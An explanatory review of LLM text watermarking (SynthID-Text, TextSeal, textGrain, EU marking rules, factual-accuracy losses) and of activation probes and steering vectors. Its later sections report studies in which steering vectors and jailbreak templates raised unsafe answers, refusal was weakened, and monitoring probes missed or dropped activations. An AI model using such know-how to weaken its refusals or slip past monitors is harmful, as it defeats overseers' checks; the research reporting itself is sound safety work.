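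For that reason, *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) replaces this random switching. It merges the keys into one virtual key and blends it with fresh random noise. When both versions produce equally varied text, TextSeal2's detection rate for 100-token answers is 8 to 22 percentage points higher than the earlier version's, at a threshold that wrongly flags one text in a thousand.

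### The live test on Gemini

Dathathri and colleagues tested the two-entrant version of SynthID-Text on real users before Google adopted it. They sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both rates are shares of the same total feedback, so they amount to one measurement.

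This is an on/off comparison under realistic conditions, and it would have exposed any broad loss of quality, such as clumsy or incoherent answers. The smallest effect it could have detected depends on how many responses users rated. If users rated 1% of responses and 80% of ratings were positive, chance alone could shift the difference by about 0.35 percentage points. One extra bad answer per thousand would then be too small an effect to detect.

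Some changes wouldn't show up in user ratings, however many were collected. A user who asks for a date and gets a plausible wrong one may well click thumbs-up. A user who sees only one answer can't tell that a thousand other people received nearly the same wording. Changes in refusals may cancel out in the ratings, because people dislike needless refusals but may reward a model for complying with a harmful request.

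Controlled studies can test more specific aspects of quality. Dathathri and colleagues had raters compare marked and unmarked answers from a Gemma model to 3,000 questions and found no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Sander and colleagues found no perceptible difference in 6,000 comparisons of TextSeal across five languages, and accuracy did not drop noticeably on 12 benchmarks. But a study with 3,000 comparisons has a margin of error of nearly 2 percentage points even if the raters always express a preference. Raters also can judge correctness only when they know the facts or check them.

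### Claude's watermark and the EU marking duty

Text watermarks became much more common in August 2026 because of European law. Information Age reports that Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated text detectable by machine, except when the text is very short. The requirement took effect on August 2. According to the marketing site Switas, systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet the requirement. About 190 organizations signed the code, but only 82 signed the part on marking, according to GeekWire. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral are among them.

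A European Commission study (2026) lists five requirements for marking techniques under Article 50: effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability. These cover how well a mark identifies text, survives editing, works across different kinds of text and providers, and lets outsiders check it. None covers whether the mark changes what the model writes, so a company could meet all five with a watermark that distorts its model's answers.

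Anthropic chose a version of SynthID-Text. Claude models launched on or after August 2 watermark all the text they generate, and users can't turn the watermark off. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. Some users objected that the watermark would degrade Claude's writing. Anthropic replies that the watermark "does not have any practical impact" on the quality or content of the output, citing its internal tests, the Gemini experiment and the rater study.

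The theory shows only that, if Claude's version uses two entrants per match, its watermark leaves each token's probability unchanged on average over keys. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and…" might continue with "overcast" or "grey" depending on the words before. But under a fixed key, the same preceding words bias the choice the same way each time, unless the program keeps track of contexts across responses. A single reader would hardly notice this, but a researcher who samples Claude a thousand times on one prompt to estimate how often it refuses could get a misleading figure.

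Anthropic also describes the watermark as working on low-stakes choices and leaving alone those with only one correct answer. In SynthID-Text, the watermark's effect on a choice depends on the model's certainty, not on the stakes. If a model gives the right date a probability of 60% and a wrong one 40%, the key determines which date is chosen, even though only one is correct, just as it does with "overcast" and "grey". On average over keys, the wrong date is no more likely than it would be without the watermark.

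The limits Anthropic states concern detecting the watermark more than its effect on Claude's behavior. Short passages contain too few word choices for reliable detection. Factual text and code contain less of the watermark because fewer of their words are open to choice. Light editing probably leaves some of the watermark, while a complete rewrite removes it. A detected watermark shows that Claude was probably involved, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A missing watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text.

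According to Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company has been extending the watermark to older models, but one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may not carry it reliably when a developer changes the temperature or two related sampling settings. The detector is in private preview for regulators, researchers, journalists and some other organizations.

Critics worry most about text that people wrote themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release written by a person could end up with an AI watermark if the press office has Claude clean it up. Stan's *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (2026) notes that the EU rules exempt text that a model has only proofread. Anthropic replies that a few corrected words usually contain too little of the watermark to detect. A translation carries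 the full watermark even when a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word of the translation. In such cases the watermark correctly shows that Claude was involved, but it does not prove that Claude was the author.

### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI set out its own plan in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* on October 5, 2026. The company describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations and is opening its detector to researchers first. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that OpenAI planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU within weeks, and that API customers anywhere in the world can opt in. OpenAI thus limits automatic marking by region, which Anthropic says it can't yet do durably.

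*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes how the system, called textGrain, combines ideas from the two main families of watermark. It borrows the randomness of the green-list design but, like Gumbel-max sampling, keeps the model's token probabilities on average. It also has an entropy budget, which limits how much of the unpredictability (entropy) of a draw the watermark may use. The rest is left to ordinary chance, so the model repeats itself less than it would under Gumbel-max sampling, but the watermark is harder to detect.

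Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag, on average, one in every 100 essays written without AI. If someone changes a quarter of the words, the detector catches only 17%. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found that TextSeal2 detects text about as well as textGrain when both keep the output equally varied. When a small model drafts the text and a larger one checks it, a common way to speed up generation, TextSeal2 caught 22 percentage points more of the 200-token answers than textGrain.

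## Whether watermarks cause factual errors

A fluent answer with a wrong date can still get a good user rating and a good perplexity score. Ye and colleagues therefore gave models a short document containing the answer to each question and counted how many more facts the models got wrong with a watermark than without one. Many chat systems similarly retrieve documents and have the model answer from them.

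### Answers drawn from a supplied document

The documents were Wikipedia passages, and the 1,000 questions were split evenly among numbers, dates, identifiers (such as names and codes) and qualitative facts (such as whether an injury was "relatively minor"). Ye and colleagues ran each model on every question with and without a watermark and measured the net loss of correct answers.

Ye and colleagues tested six watermarks, including three familiar ones: the green list, Gumbel-max sampling and a version of SynthID-Text. SWEET is a green list that leaves highly predictable tokens unmarked. DiPmark uses the key to shuffle the vocabulary while preserving token probabilities, and GumbelSoft modifies Gumbel-max sampling so that repeated answers vary. They tuned each watermark until the detector caught a set share of marked answers while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. The table gives the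 net loss in accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

| Watermark | Loss at 50% detection | Loss at 90% detection | Loss at 98% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| DiPmark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B produced similar figures. Under the green list, numbers and dates were affected more than the other two kinds of fact, though Ye and colleagues show this breakdown only in a plot, without the values. In one of their examples, a document gives a patient's glucose range as 145–162 mg/dL and the nighttime low as 78. The watermarked answer gives them as 145–160 and 73, and its wording looks normal.

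The largest losses partly reflect how hard it is to watermark short factual answers. Without a watermark, the answers had a perplexity of only 1.45, so the model rarely had more than one likely word to choose from. Making 90% of the answers detectable required a bias toward the green list strong enough to raise perplexity to 13. At 50% detection, perplexity was 3.0 and the loss was about 2 points.

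SWEET did no better than the plain green list because, as Ye and colleagues found, models were often unsure enough about a number or date for SWEET to mark it. This finding also weakens Anthropic's assurance that a watermark has no word choice to influence where only one word is correct.

### The current token and the text before it

A watermark can make a model write the wrong date by changing the choice of the date token itself, or by changing earlier words so that the model scores the date differently. To isolate the second effect, Ye and colleagues watermarked the ordinary words of an answer but switched the watermark off whenever the next token was a fact. They measured how much of the model's attention went to the words in the document that contained the answer.

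Under all six watermarks, attention to the evidence still fell, and fell further as the preceding text became more detectable. Nothing altered the factual token itself, so the drop must have come through the preceding text.

The researchers also tested whether the effect builds up over successive answers. They had the model answer three questions about the same document and varied whether one of them came first, second or third. The later that question came, the less the watermarked model relied on the evidence to answer it, while position mattered much less without a watermark.

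When the green list spared factual tokens, the remaining errors followed the same pattern, growing more common further into the answer. After about 70 tokens, they outnumbered the errors that sparing those tokens had prevented. A date in the third paragraph of a summary may therefore be more likely to be wrong than one in the first sentence.

A model may copy a date correctly while attending to it less, so a drop in attention does not prove that the model is ignoring the evidence. A better test is to restore the attention and see whether the errors disappear.

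### Exempting facts and restoring attention

Ye and colleagues' first repair exempts factual tokens from the watermark. Before generation, a program collects the names, dates, numbers and codes in the document, and the watermark does not change the scores of those tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B at 90% detection, this reduced the green-list watermark's loss from 12.9 points to 2.4.

As defined, this repair doesn't cover wrong answers that are absent from the document. Suppose the document contains only the date May 12, and the model also assigns some probability to May 21. If "21" appears nowhere in the document, it is not exempt and still gets the green-list bonus when it is green. The repair should therefore work best when the wrong answer is another fact from the same document.

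The second repair increases the model's attention to the factual words in the document. At each step, the program adds a constant λ (lambda) to their attention scores before softmax turns the scores into shares. If those words would have received 10% of the attention, a λ of 0.5 raises their share to about 15%. The program sets λ based on how strongly the text so far is watermarked and how far the model is into its answer, using a relationship fitted on separate data.

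| Watermark, at 90% detection | No repair | Facts exempt | Facts exempt and attention restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 12.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| SWEET | 15.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| GumbelSoft | 8.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| DiPmark | 6.8 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Gumbel-max | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| SynthID-style | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Together the repairs removed about 90% of the loss. Exempt tokens carry no watermark, so the researchers retuned the watermark's strength each time to keep the detection rate at 90%. Generation slowed by about 1%. The green-list watermark's loss was 9.6 points with DoLa and 3.2 points with DeCoRe, two general methods for reducing factual errors. At a 98% detection rate, its loss was still 6.3 points with the combined repairs.

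Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with the watermark. Directing a model's attention to the relevant facts could make an unmarked model more accurate too, but Ye and colleagues compare the repaired models with an unmarked model that gets no such help. Such a gain can offset the watermark's interference without removing it, as can choosing the best of several marked answers. The second repair also requires access to the model's attention scores, so people who use a model through an API can't apply it.

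### Leaving the reasoning unmarked

For models that write a chain of thought, a simpler option is to start the watermark only when the answer begins. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose such a design, ReasonMark, in *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer*. The model reasons without a watermark, so watermarking does not change the distribution of its reasoning.

ReasonMark then applies a green list to the answer, but varies the bonus. It picks out the tokens that seem to have mattered most in the reasoning and combines their numerical representations into a single direction. Green tokens whose representations point in this direction get a larger bonus, so the watermark tends to favor words that fit the reasoning.

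On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, the model Qwen3-32B scored 70.0% without a watermark, 69.9% with ReasonMark and 69.2% with the ordinary green list. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the scores were 94.0%, 94.0% and 93.0%. ReasonMark was also slightly easier to detect than the green list.

The differences between the two watermarks are small, and ReasonMark changes two things at once, so the scores do not show how much the unmarked reasoning contributed. Leaving the reasoning unmarked does have a clear advantage in principle, because by the time the watermark starts, the model has usually reached its result and gives the correct number a very high probability. The drawback is that nobody can trace the reasoning if someone copies it. TextSeal is meant to reveal when another company has trained a model on such reasoning, which requires marking it.

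### Why a loss is surprising for some watermarks

The green list and SWEET both tend to make unlikely tokens more likely, which may explain the losses under them. The losses under DiPmark, Gumbel-max sampling and the SynthID-style watermark are harder to explain.

If a watermark preserves the distribution of whole responses, each possible response is as likely as before, on average over keys. Whether a response is correct depends only on its text, so the chance of a correct response also stays the same on average, although some keys raise it and others lower it. Nor can the watermark cause drift on average by reducing attention to the evidence, because the marked prefixes, averaged over keys, have the same distribution as the unmarked model's.

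This guarantee can fail when a context repeats within a response, but Ye and colleagues used settings that prevented any run of three tokens from occurring twice. Repetition therefore can't be the cause for watermarks that hash three or more tokens, such as SynthID-Text and TextSeal.

Ye and colleagues drew tokens at random in both the marked and unmarked runs, with a temperature of 0.7 and the same limits on unlikely tokens. The unmarked model therefore didn't have the unfair advantage in accuracy that always choosing its most probable token would have given it, so the baseline doesn't explain the loss either.

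They report no second unmarked run. In an additional test, TextSeal turned 77 of the 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right, lowering accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. Two unmarked runs would probably also disagree on many answers, but if each of the 115 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand trials. The loss would therefore probably have remained even with a second unmarked run as a control.

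Some of the reported ranges are puzzlingly narrow. With 1,000 pairs and counts like these, the margin of error should be about 2 points, as it is for TextSeal. Ye and colleagues report a loss of 3.6 points for Unbiased Watermark, another distribution-preserving design, with a range of only 3.1 to 3.9. Averaging over several runs could make the range this narrow, but they describe a single set of 1,000 pairs.

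They also don't report how many keys they used, which matters more. A margin of error calculated from 1,000 questions shows how much the result might change with different questions, but not with a different key.

### What a single key could do

A watermark with a fixed key could shift accuracy across a whole test, just as it could shift refusals. If the watermark hashes only tokens that are the same before every answer, the first word of all 1,000 answers depends on the same random numbers.

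Suppose a model restates the question at the start of half its answers and goes straight to the fact in the other half. Suppose it is right 92% of the time when it restates the question and 86% when it doesn't. Without a watermark, its accuracy is 89%. Under Gumbel-max sampling with one key, every answer might go straight to the fact, and accuracy would fall to 86%. With another key, every answer could restate the question, and accuracy would rise to 92%. Testing more questions wouldn't average out the difference, because the same random draw would choose the opening of every answer.

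This explanation is an inference from how the hash works, and Ye and colleagues do not discuss it. In *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, Keyvan (2026) suggests that a fixed key could make answers to different prompts more alike wherever they share a short phrase, but Keyvan is discussing variety rather than accuracy.

A result from Sander and colleagues looks very much like this effect. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, their model's score fell from 97.0% to 93.3% with the TextSeal watermark at a temperature of 0.6, and from 98.2% to 94.5% at 1.0. Every answer that failed only with the watermark used a feature called List without importing it. The watermark would produce this pattern if its key made the model skip the import line whenever the same tokens came before it, although Sander and colleagues attribute the failures to minor formatting omissions. When they reran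 some of their benchmarks with several seeds and keys, the differences between watermarked and unwatermarked answers were no larger than the variation between runs.

A fixed key explains Ye and colleagues' results less well. It should raise accuracy about as often as it lowers it, yet each of the three distribution-preserving watermarks in their main experiment lowered accuracy in all three models. If the nine results were independent, all nine would be drops by chance only about once in 500 times. The models also have different vocabularies, so even a shared key would favor different words in each.

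An implementation that doesn't fully preserve the probabilities would explain the pattern more easily. The program has to apply the watermark to the final probabilities, after adjusting them for temperature. Suppose the right token has a probability of 90% at a temperature of 1. At 0.7, its probability is about 96%. If a program mistakenly applied Gumbel-max sampling to the original probabilities, the wrong token would appear 10% of the time instead of 4%. There is no direct evidence that Ye and colleagues made this mistake. But their losses grow with the detection rate, while a watermark that preserves the probabilities should cause no average loss at any strength. Standard Gumbel-max sampling also has no strength setting, and they don't explain what they adjusted to change its detection rate.

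Liu and colleagues' results raise the same question. They found that SynthID-Text cut Qwen3-32B's AIME score from 70.0% to 52.3% and raised perplexity on ordinary text, although the two-entrant version should neither lower scores nor raise perplexity on average over keys.

### The dispute over deployed watermarks

Anthropic and the experts behind the EU's code of practice say that watermarks do no practical harm. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, a University of Sheffield professor who co-chaired the drafting of the code, says quality suffers only in very short texts, below about 200 tokens. Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa, another co-chair, agrees, and a European Commission spokesperson also denies that the rules make AI writing worse.

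The two sides are partly talking about different texts. Ye and colleagues limited answers to 300 tokens, which may have put many of them near or below Bontcheva's threshold. Sander and colleagues, whose results support the providers, tested a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, mostly on tasks that don't involve copying facts from a document. At a temperature of 0.6, the model averaged 70.6% across 12 benchmarks both with and without TextSeal. At 1.0, it averaged 69.1% with TextSeal and 69.3% without it.

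A test by the security company Lasso Security gives the critics some support. *The Provenance Tax* tested the version of SynthID-Text that preserves token probabilities and found changes in refusals and in tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. The effects depended on the model and the key, and changes in opposite directions could cancel in the overall score. *Watermarking IA* (Blanco, 2026) reports that tool calls became less accurate in six of seven models. If the watermark made no difference on average, accuracy would still fall in at least six of seven models about one time in 16, so this is weak evidence of a general loss.

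Even a watermark with no average loss can make errors harder to catch. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks* (2025) argues that guarantees about a single query give "a false sense of security over quality preservation", because people usually make many queries. Keyvan gives the example of asking a model the same question several times to check whether it is sure. If a model gives a wrong date 40% of the time, three independent answers will all be wrong only 6% of the time. Under Gumbel-max sampling with a single key, the three answers are identical, so all three are wrong 40% of the time and their agreement looks like confirmation.

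A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle whether distribution-preserving watermarks reduce accuracy. Researchers would run Ye and colleagues' questions four ways: twice without a watermark, once with a fixed key and once with a new random key for every question. The last run averages over 1,000 keys, so a watermark that preserves the distribution should show no net loss there beyond chance. A loss that appeared only with the fixed key would be due to that key, while a loss that remained with new keys would mean the program was not preserving the probabilities. Repeating each run ten times would reduce the margin of error to about 0.7 points, enough to detect the losses that Ye and colleagues report at 90% detection.

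The fixed-key run would also need repeating with perhaps 20 different keys. An operator who keeps one key for months gets that key's effect rather than the average, so the spread between keys matters even if the average loss is zero. If the spread is large, the operator could test several keys before release and choose one that keeps accuracy and refusals close to the unmarked model's.

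## Reading a direction inside the model and adding it

Probes and steering vectors both work on a model's activations. The activation at one layer is a list of numbers (5,120 in Qwen3.5-27B), which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many behaviors correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in this space. A probe measures how far the point lies along the direction, and steering moves the point along it.

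### How researchers find a direction

The usual method compares pairs of texts that differ in one behavior and in as little else as possible. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, give a model a multiple-choice question followed by the answer letter that expresses a trait, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They run the model again on the same question with the opposite letter, subtract the second activation from the first, and average the differences over many questions:

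v = (1/N) Σ [h(question, answer with the trait) − h(question, answer without it)]

Here h is the activation at the answer letter and N is the number of questions. Averaging keeps the difference the pairs share and cancels what varies between them. If activations had only two numbers and three pairs gave differences of (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), the average would be (2, 0). But the average also keeps any other consistent difference between the two sides. If the sycophantic answers are usually more enthusiastic, the vector will partly represent enthusiasm too.

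The direction for refusal comes from a similar subtraction. Li and colleagues take the average activation at the end of harmful requests and subtract the average at the end of harmless ones. They do this at several layers and keep the direction that best controls refusal in a separate test.

### A dot product and an addition

A program reads an activation h along a direction r of length 1 by computing the dot product h·r, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A simple probe adds a constant to the result and flags the text if the total exceeds a threshold. Probes usually learn their direction from labeled examples instead of averaging differences, but they compute the dot product the same way. The program sends nothing back to the model, so reading doesn't change any later computation, apart from small numerical effects that the copying code can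 cause.

Steering replaces h with h + αv, where α is the strength. Suppose a steering vector v has length 1 and its cosine with the refusal direction r is 0.3. The cosine measures how closely two directions agree, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical, and for vectors of length 1 it equals their dot product. Adding 8 units of v gives

(h + 8v)·r = h·r + 8 × 0.3 = h·r + 2.4

The refusal reading rises by 2.4, although nobody intended to change refusal. If harmful requests have an average reading of 3 and harmless ones 0, the later layers now receive a reading of 2.4 for an average harmless request, close to that of a harmful one. With a cosine of −0.3, the reading for an average harmful request would instead drop from 3 to 0.6, close to that of a harmless one.

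The 2.4 applies only at the layer where the program adds the vector. Later layers transform the altered activations in ways that a single dot product can't describe.

A direction that works for reading a behavior may not work for steering it. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, trained a probe for each of 67 behaviors in three models. Adding the steering vector for a behavior reliably changed that behavior for only 52 of the 67 in two models and 47 in the third. Only 37 to 46 probes per model detected their behavior well enough for the main tests.

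### Steering vectors that overlap with refusal

Li and colleagues measured how ordinary steering vectors affect safety. They tested six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors for traits with no obvious link to refusal, such as openness, self-awareness and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. They used a judge model to count unsafe answers to harmful requests.

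On plain requests, steering usually changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points, but some changes were larger. For example, steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model toward self-awareness raised the share from 4% to 42%. When the researchers wrapped the requests in simple templates meant to get around refusal training, some vectors raised the share by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50.

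A trait's name poorly predicted how steering toward it affected safety. Steering toward coordination with other AIs made models safer, and so did steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights, though the latter also made them refuse more harmless requests. The steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. Vectors pointing partly along the refusal direction reduced unsafe answers, and vectors pointing partly against it increased them. Under one of the two templates, this cosine accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B.

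These percentages are based on few data points, since the reported statistics imply about nine vectors per model. The vectors also fall into two groups, one aligned with refusal and one opposed to it, so a high percentage could reflect little more than the difference between the groups.

A more direct test is to remove the overlap. In the worked example, subtracting 0.3r from v leaves a vector that no longer moves the refusal reading at that layer. Li and colleagues did this to all their vectors. In the five larger models, the changes in safety shrank by only about 15% to 25%, so the overlap doesn't explain the whole effect. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model under one template, for example, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

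Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the part the experiment removed. Either could be true, and the cosine may also be a marker for something else the safety-reducing vectors share, such as a general push toward compliance. The removal shows that the overlap causes some of the damage, but most of it is still unexplained.

### Narrow vectors and broad misbehavior

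A steering vector's effect can also carry over from one narrow task to many unrelated ones. Researchers had already found that training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave on topics unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether a steering vector can do the same without any training of the steered model.

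They built their vectors by comparing two models instead of two texts. They trained a copy of a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, ran the copy and the original on the same prompts, and averaged the differences between their activations. They then added three times this average to the original model, at a few middle layers, while it read the prompt and wrote the first three tokens of its answer.

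The test used 613 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. A response counted if judge models found it both harmful and coherent. On StrongREJECT, the unsteered models gave such responses to between 0% and 3% of requests, and the steered models to between 11% and 58%. In all six cases, the steered model gave such responses more often than the copy trained on insecure code. A strength of 3 moves the activations at those layers three times as far, on average, as the training did, which makes this result less surprising.

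The steering also stopped after three generated tokens, although answers could run to 600. The model generated the rest of each answer from the altered prefix and the stored attention data.

The effect depended heavily on strength. This table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B when Cao and colleagues steered its first 16 layers.

| Strength | Harmful and coherent responses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
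| 2 | 8.6% |
| 2.5 | 37.4% |
| 3 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 0% |

The decline after 2.5 occurred because responses became incoherent, not because they became safer. At a strength of 3, only 63 of the 313 responses were still coherent, and 40 of those were harmful. At 5, only four were coherent, and the rest had broken down into fragments and repeated markers. A researcher who tested only strengths of 1 and 5 would have concluded that the vector was harmless.

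The choice of layers also mattered. At a strength of 3, steering layers 22 to 25 made 33.6% of responses harmful and coherent, compared with 14.4% for layers 21 to 24 and 0.3% for layers 24 and 25 alone. The last setting also steered fewer layers, so its low rate doesn't show that later layers are immune. The main experiment gave 23.3% for layers 22 to 25 with what appear to be the same settings, and a 10-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce with 313 prompts.

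Both collections consist of harmful requests, so a model that had only become less inclined to refuse would score badly on both. Cao and colleagues note that a model with emergent misalignment in the original sense may still refuse direct harmful requests yet give disturbing answers to open-ended questions. Their results instead show a broad loss of refusal, which the overlap that Li and colleagues describe might partly explain. Measuring the cosine between the insecure-code vector and the refusal direction could test this.

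### Forecasting what else a vector will move

Ong and colleagues measured a far wider range of side effects. For each steering vector, they generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each of five strengths, and a judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly from 1 to 4. They generated about 128,000 answers with each of three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 behaviors besides its own. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B came from steering toward clear explanations of policy, which increased how much initiative the model took by more than a point. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which the vector made answers either more elaborate or more terse.

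The best cosine measure of similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Cosine similarity is the same whichever of two vectors is added, but the side effects often differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

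Ong and colleagues also found that a vector's cosine with the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. Model size may explain the difference, because Ong and colleagues ran this check on Gemma-3-4B, and Li and colleagues also found no relationship in their smallest model. Li and colleagues also got their clearest results from prompts designed to break refusal, which Ong and colleagues did not use. In a small model, a low cosine with refusal is not good evidence that a vector is safe.

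To forecast side effects, Ong and colleagues used only text from the unsteered model. They fitted a linear map W that predicts the activations a few layers after the steering point from those at the steering point. If v is the steering vector for one behavior and r is the probe direction for another, the forecast is

predicted side effect = (Wv)·r

The map carries the steering vector forward to the layer where the probe reads it. One behavior supplies the steering vector and the other supplies the probe, so swapping the two behaviors can change this forecast, though it would not change a cosine.

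In the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. A plain cosine got it right 66% to 75% of the time, and its difference from the forecast could be due to chance. The forecast ranked side effects more accurately than the cosine, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 against 0.14 to 0.28. But that tenth of cases included only about a fifth of the largest actual side effects, so the method is better for choosing what to test than for showing that a vector is safe.

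All of these scores depend on judge models. Two judges agreed closely, but a human rater's ordering matched the main judge's well on only four of 15 behaviors.

### Steering as a measuring tool

Researchers often steer a model to find out what a concept does inside it. For example, they might suppress evaluation awareness and see whether the model behaves worse. If the behavior changes, the experiment shows only that adding this vector changed it, and the concept itself may not be responsible. A vector meant to steer a model toward coordination with other AIs might reduce unsafe answers because it points partly along the refusal direction. Someone who saw that result might wrongly conclude that cooperative models are safer.

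A common control is to add random vectors of the same length. If they change the behavior as much as the named vector does, the cause is probably the size of the disturbance. In a check by Ong and colleagues, random vectors moved scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. But the check covered just six cases with one random seed, and Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random vectors weakened refusal and made models comply with more harmful requests. Researchers therefore need to run this control on their own model, with a fair number of vectors. If the named vector were no different from a random one, it would still have a larger effect than all of 19 random vectors 1 time in 20.

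Passing this control provides little evidence that the effect comes from the named concept. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 0.014, so adding 8 units of a random vector would move the refusal reading by only about 0.1, compared with 2.4 in the worked example. Because random vectors barely change the refusal reading, comparing the named vector with them can't show whether it works by changing that reading.

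A stricter comparison uses a vector built in the same way from different material. Cao and colleagues made one from a model trained on secure code, and it produced no harmful responses on either collection. But they did not rescale the two vectors to the same length. If training on secure code changed the activations less, the secure-code vector was also weaker, and the strength table shows how much a vector's strength can affect the results.

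Testing several strengths guards against mistaking broken text for a real change. Ong and colleagues limited each vector to strengths at which the text stayed varied and its perplexity under the unsteered model rose by no more than 20%. A steady increase with strength shows that the vector has an effect, but not that the intended part causes it, because any unintended part grows at the same rate. Checks on unrelated behaviors can expose the unintended part if they include a behavior it affects, but with 22 to 33 side effects per vector, a short list will miss many.

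Removing a suspected component, as Li and colleagues did, comes closest to testing a rival explanation. But researchers can remove only directions they have already identified, and a large effect remained in Li and colleagues' experiment, so one direction can leave much of an effect unexplained.

### Probes on deployed models

Developers who only want to know what a model is doing can read the direction without adding it. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that simple linear probes, which reuse activations the model has already computed, detected attempts to get around a model's safeguards about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed systems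 in which a probe screens the traffic first.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind Google's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging the scores of all tokens dilutes the harmful ones. If 10 harmful tokens score 5 each and 9,990 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.99 and the probe doesn't flag the text. Using the highest score instead avoids this, but a longer text then has more chances to trigger a false alarm. The most accurate arrangement used the probe alone for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model.

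A newer probe reads every token, including those the model writes. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained it on Reflection AI's model Beam, using about a million labeled passages. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each score also reflects what came before. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set. On new conversations, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a language model reading the text, detected 72.7%.

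The comparison favors the probe because it was trained on labels produced under the same policy as the test labels. On a separate set of single requests, the language models did better when few false alarms were acceptable. The probe's headline figure also overstates its precision within a conversation. It flagged 0.8% of passages in entirely harmless conversations, but 21% of the harmless passages in conversations that contained harm elsewhere. Some of those flagged passages may have been mislabeled as harmless, since many looked harmful when the researchers read them. The rest are false records, even though the probe did not change the model's behavior.

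### When a reading changes the output

A probe only measures a model until something acts on its score. Khatri (2026) distinguishes two modes in *Undercurrent*, a software library for running probes on live models. An asynchronous probe processes copies of the activations without making generation wait. An inline probe pauses generation while it runs and can end the response.

Even in the first mode, the operator has to choose between a complete record and undisturbed generation. Copies wait in a queue that holds 32 entries by default. If the probe falls behind, the library normally discards the oldest copies, which leaves gaps in the record but doesn't slow generation. The operator can choose to keep every copy, but generation then slows to the speed of the probe.

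An operator can also have the program stop a response if an inline probe exceeds a time limit. A harmless answer may then end early because the server was busy. On servers that process many requests together, waiting for one probe delays all of them.

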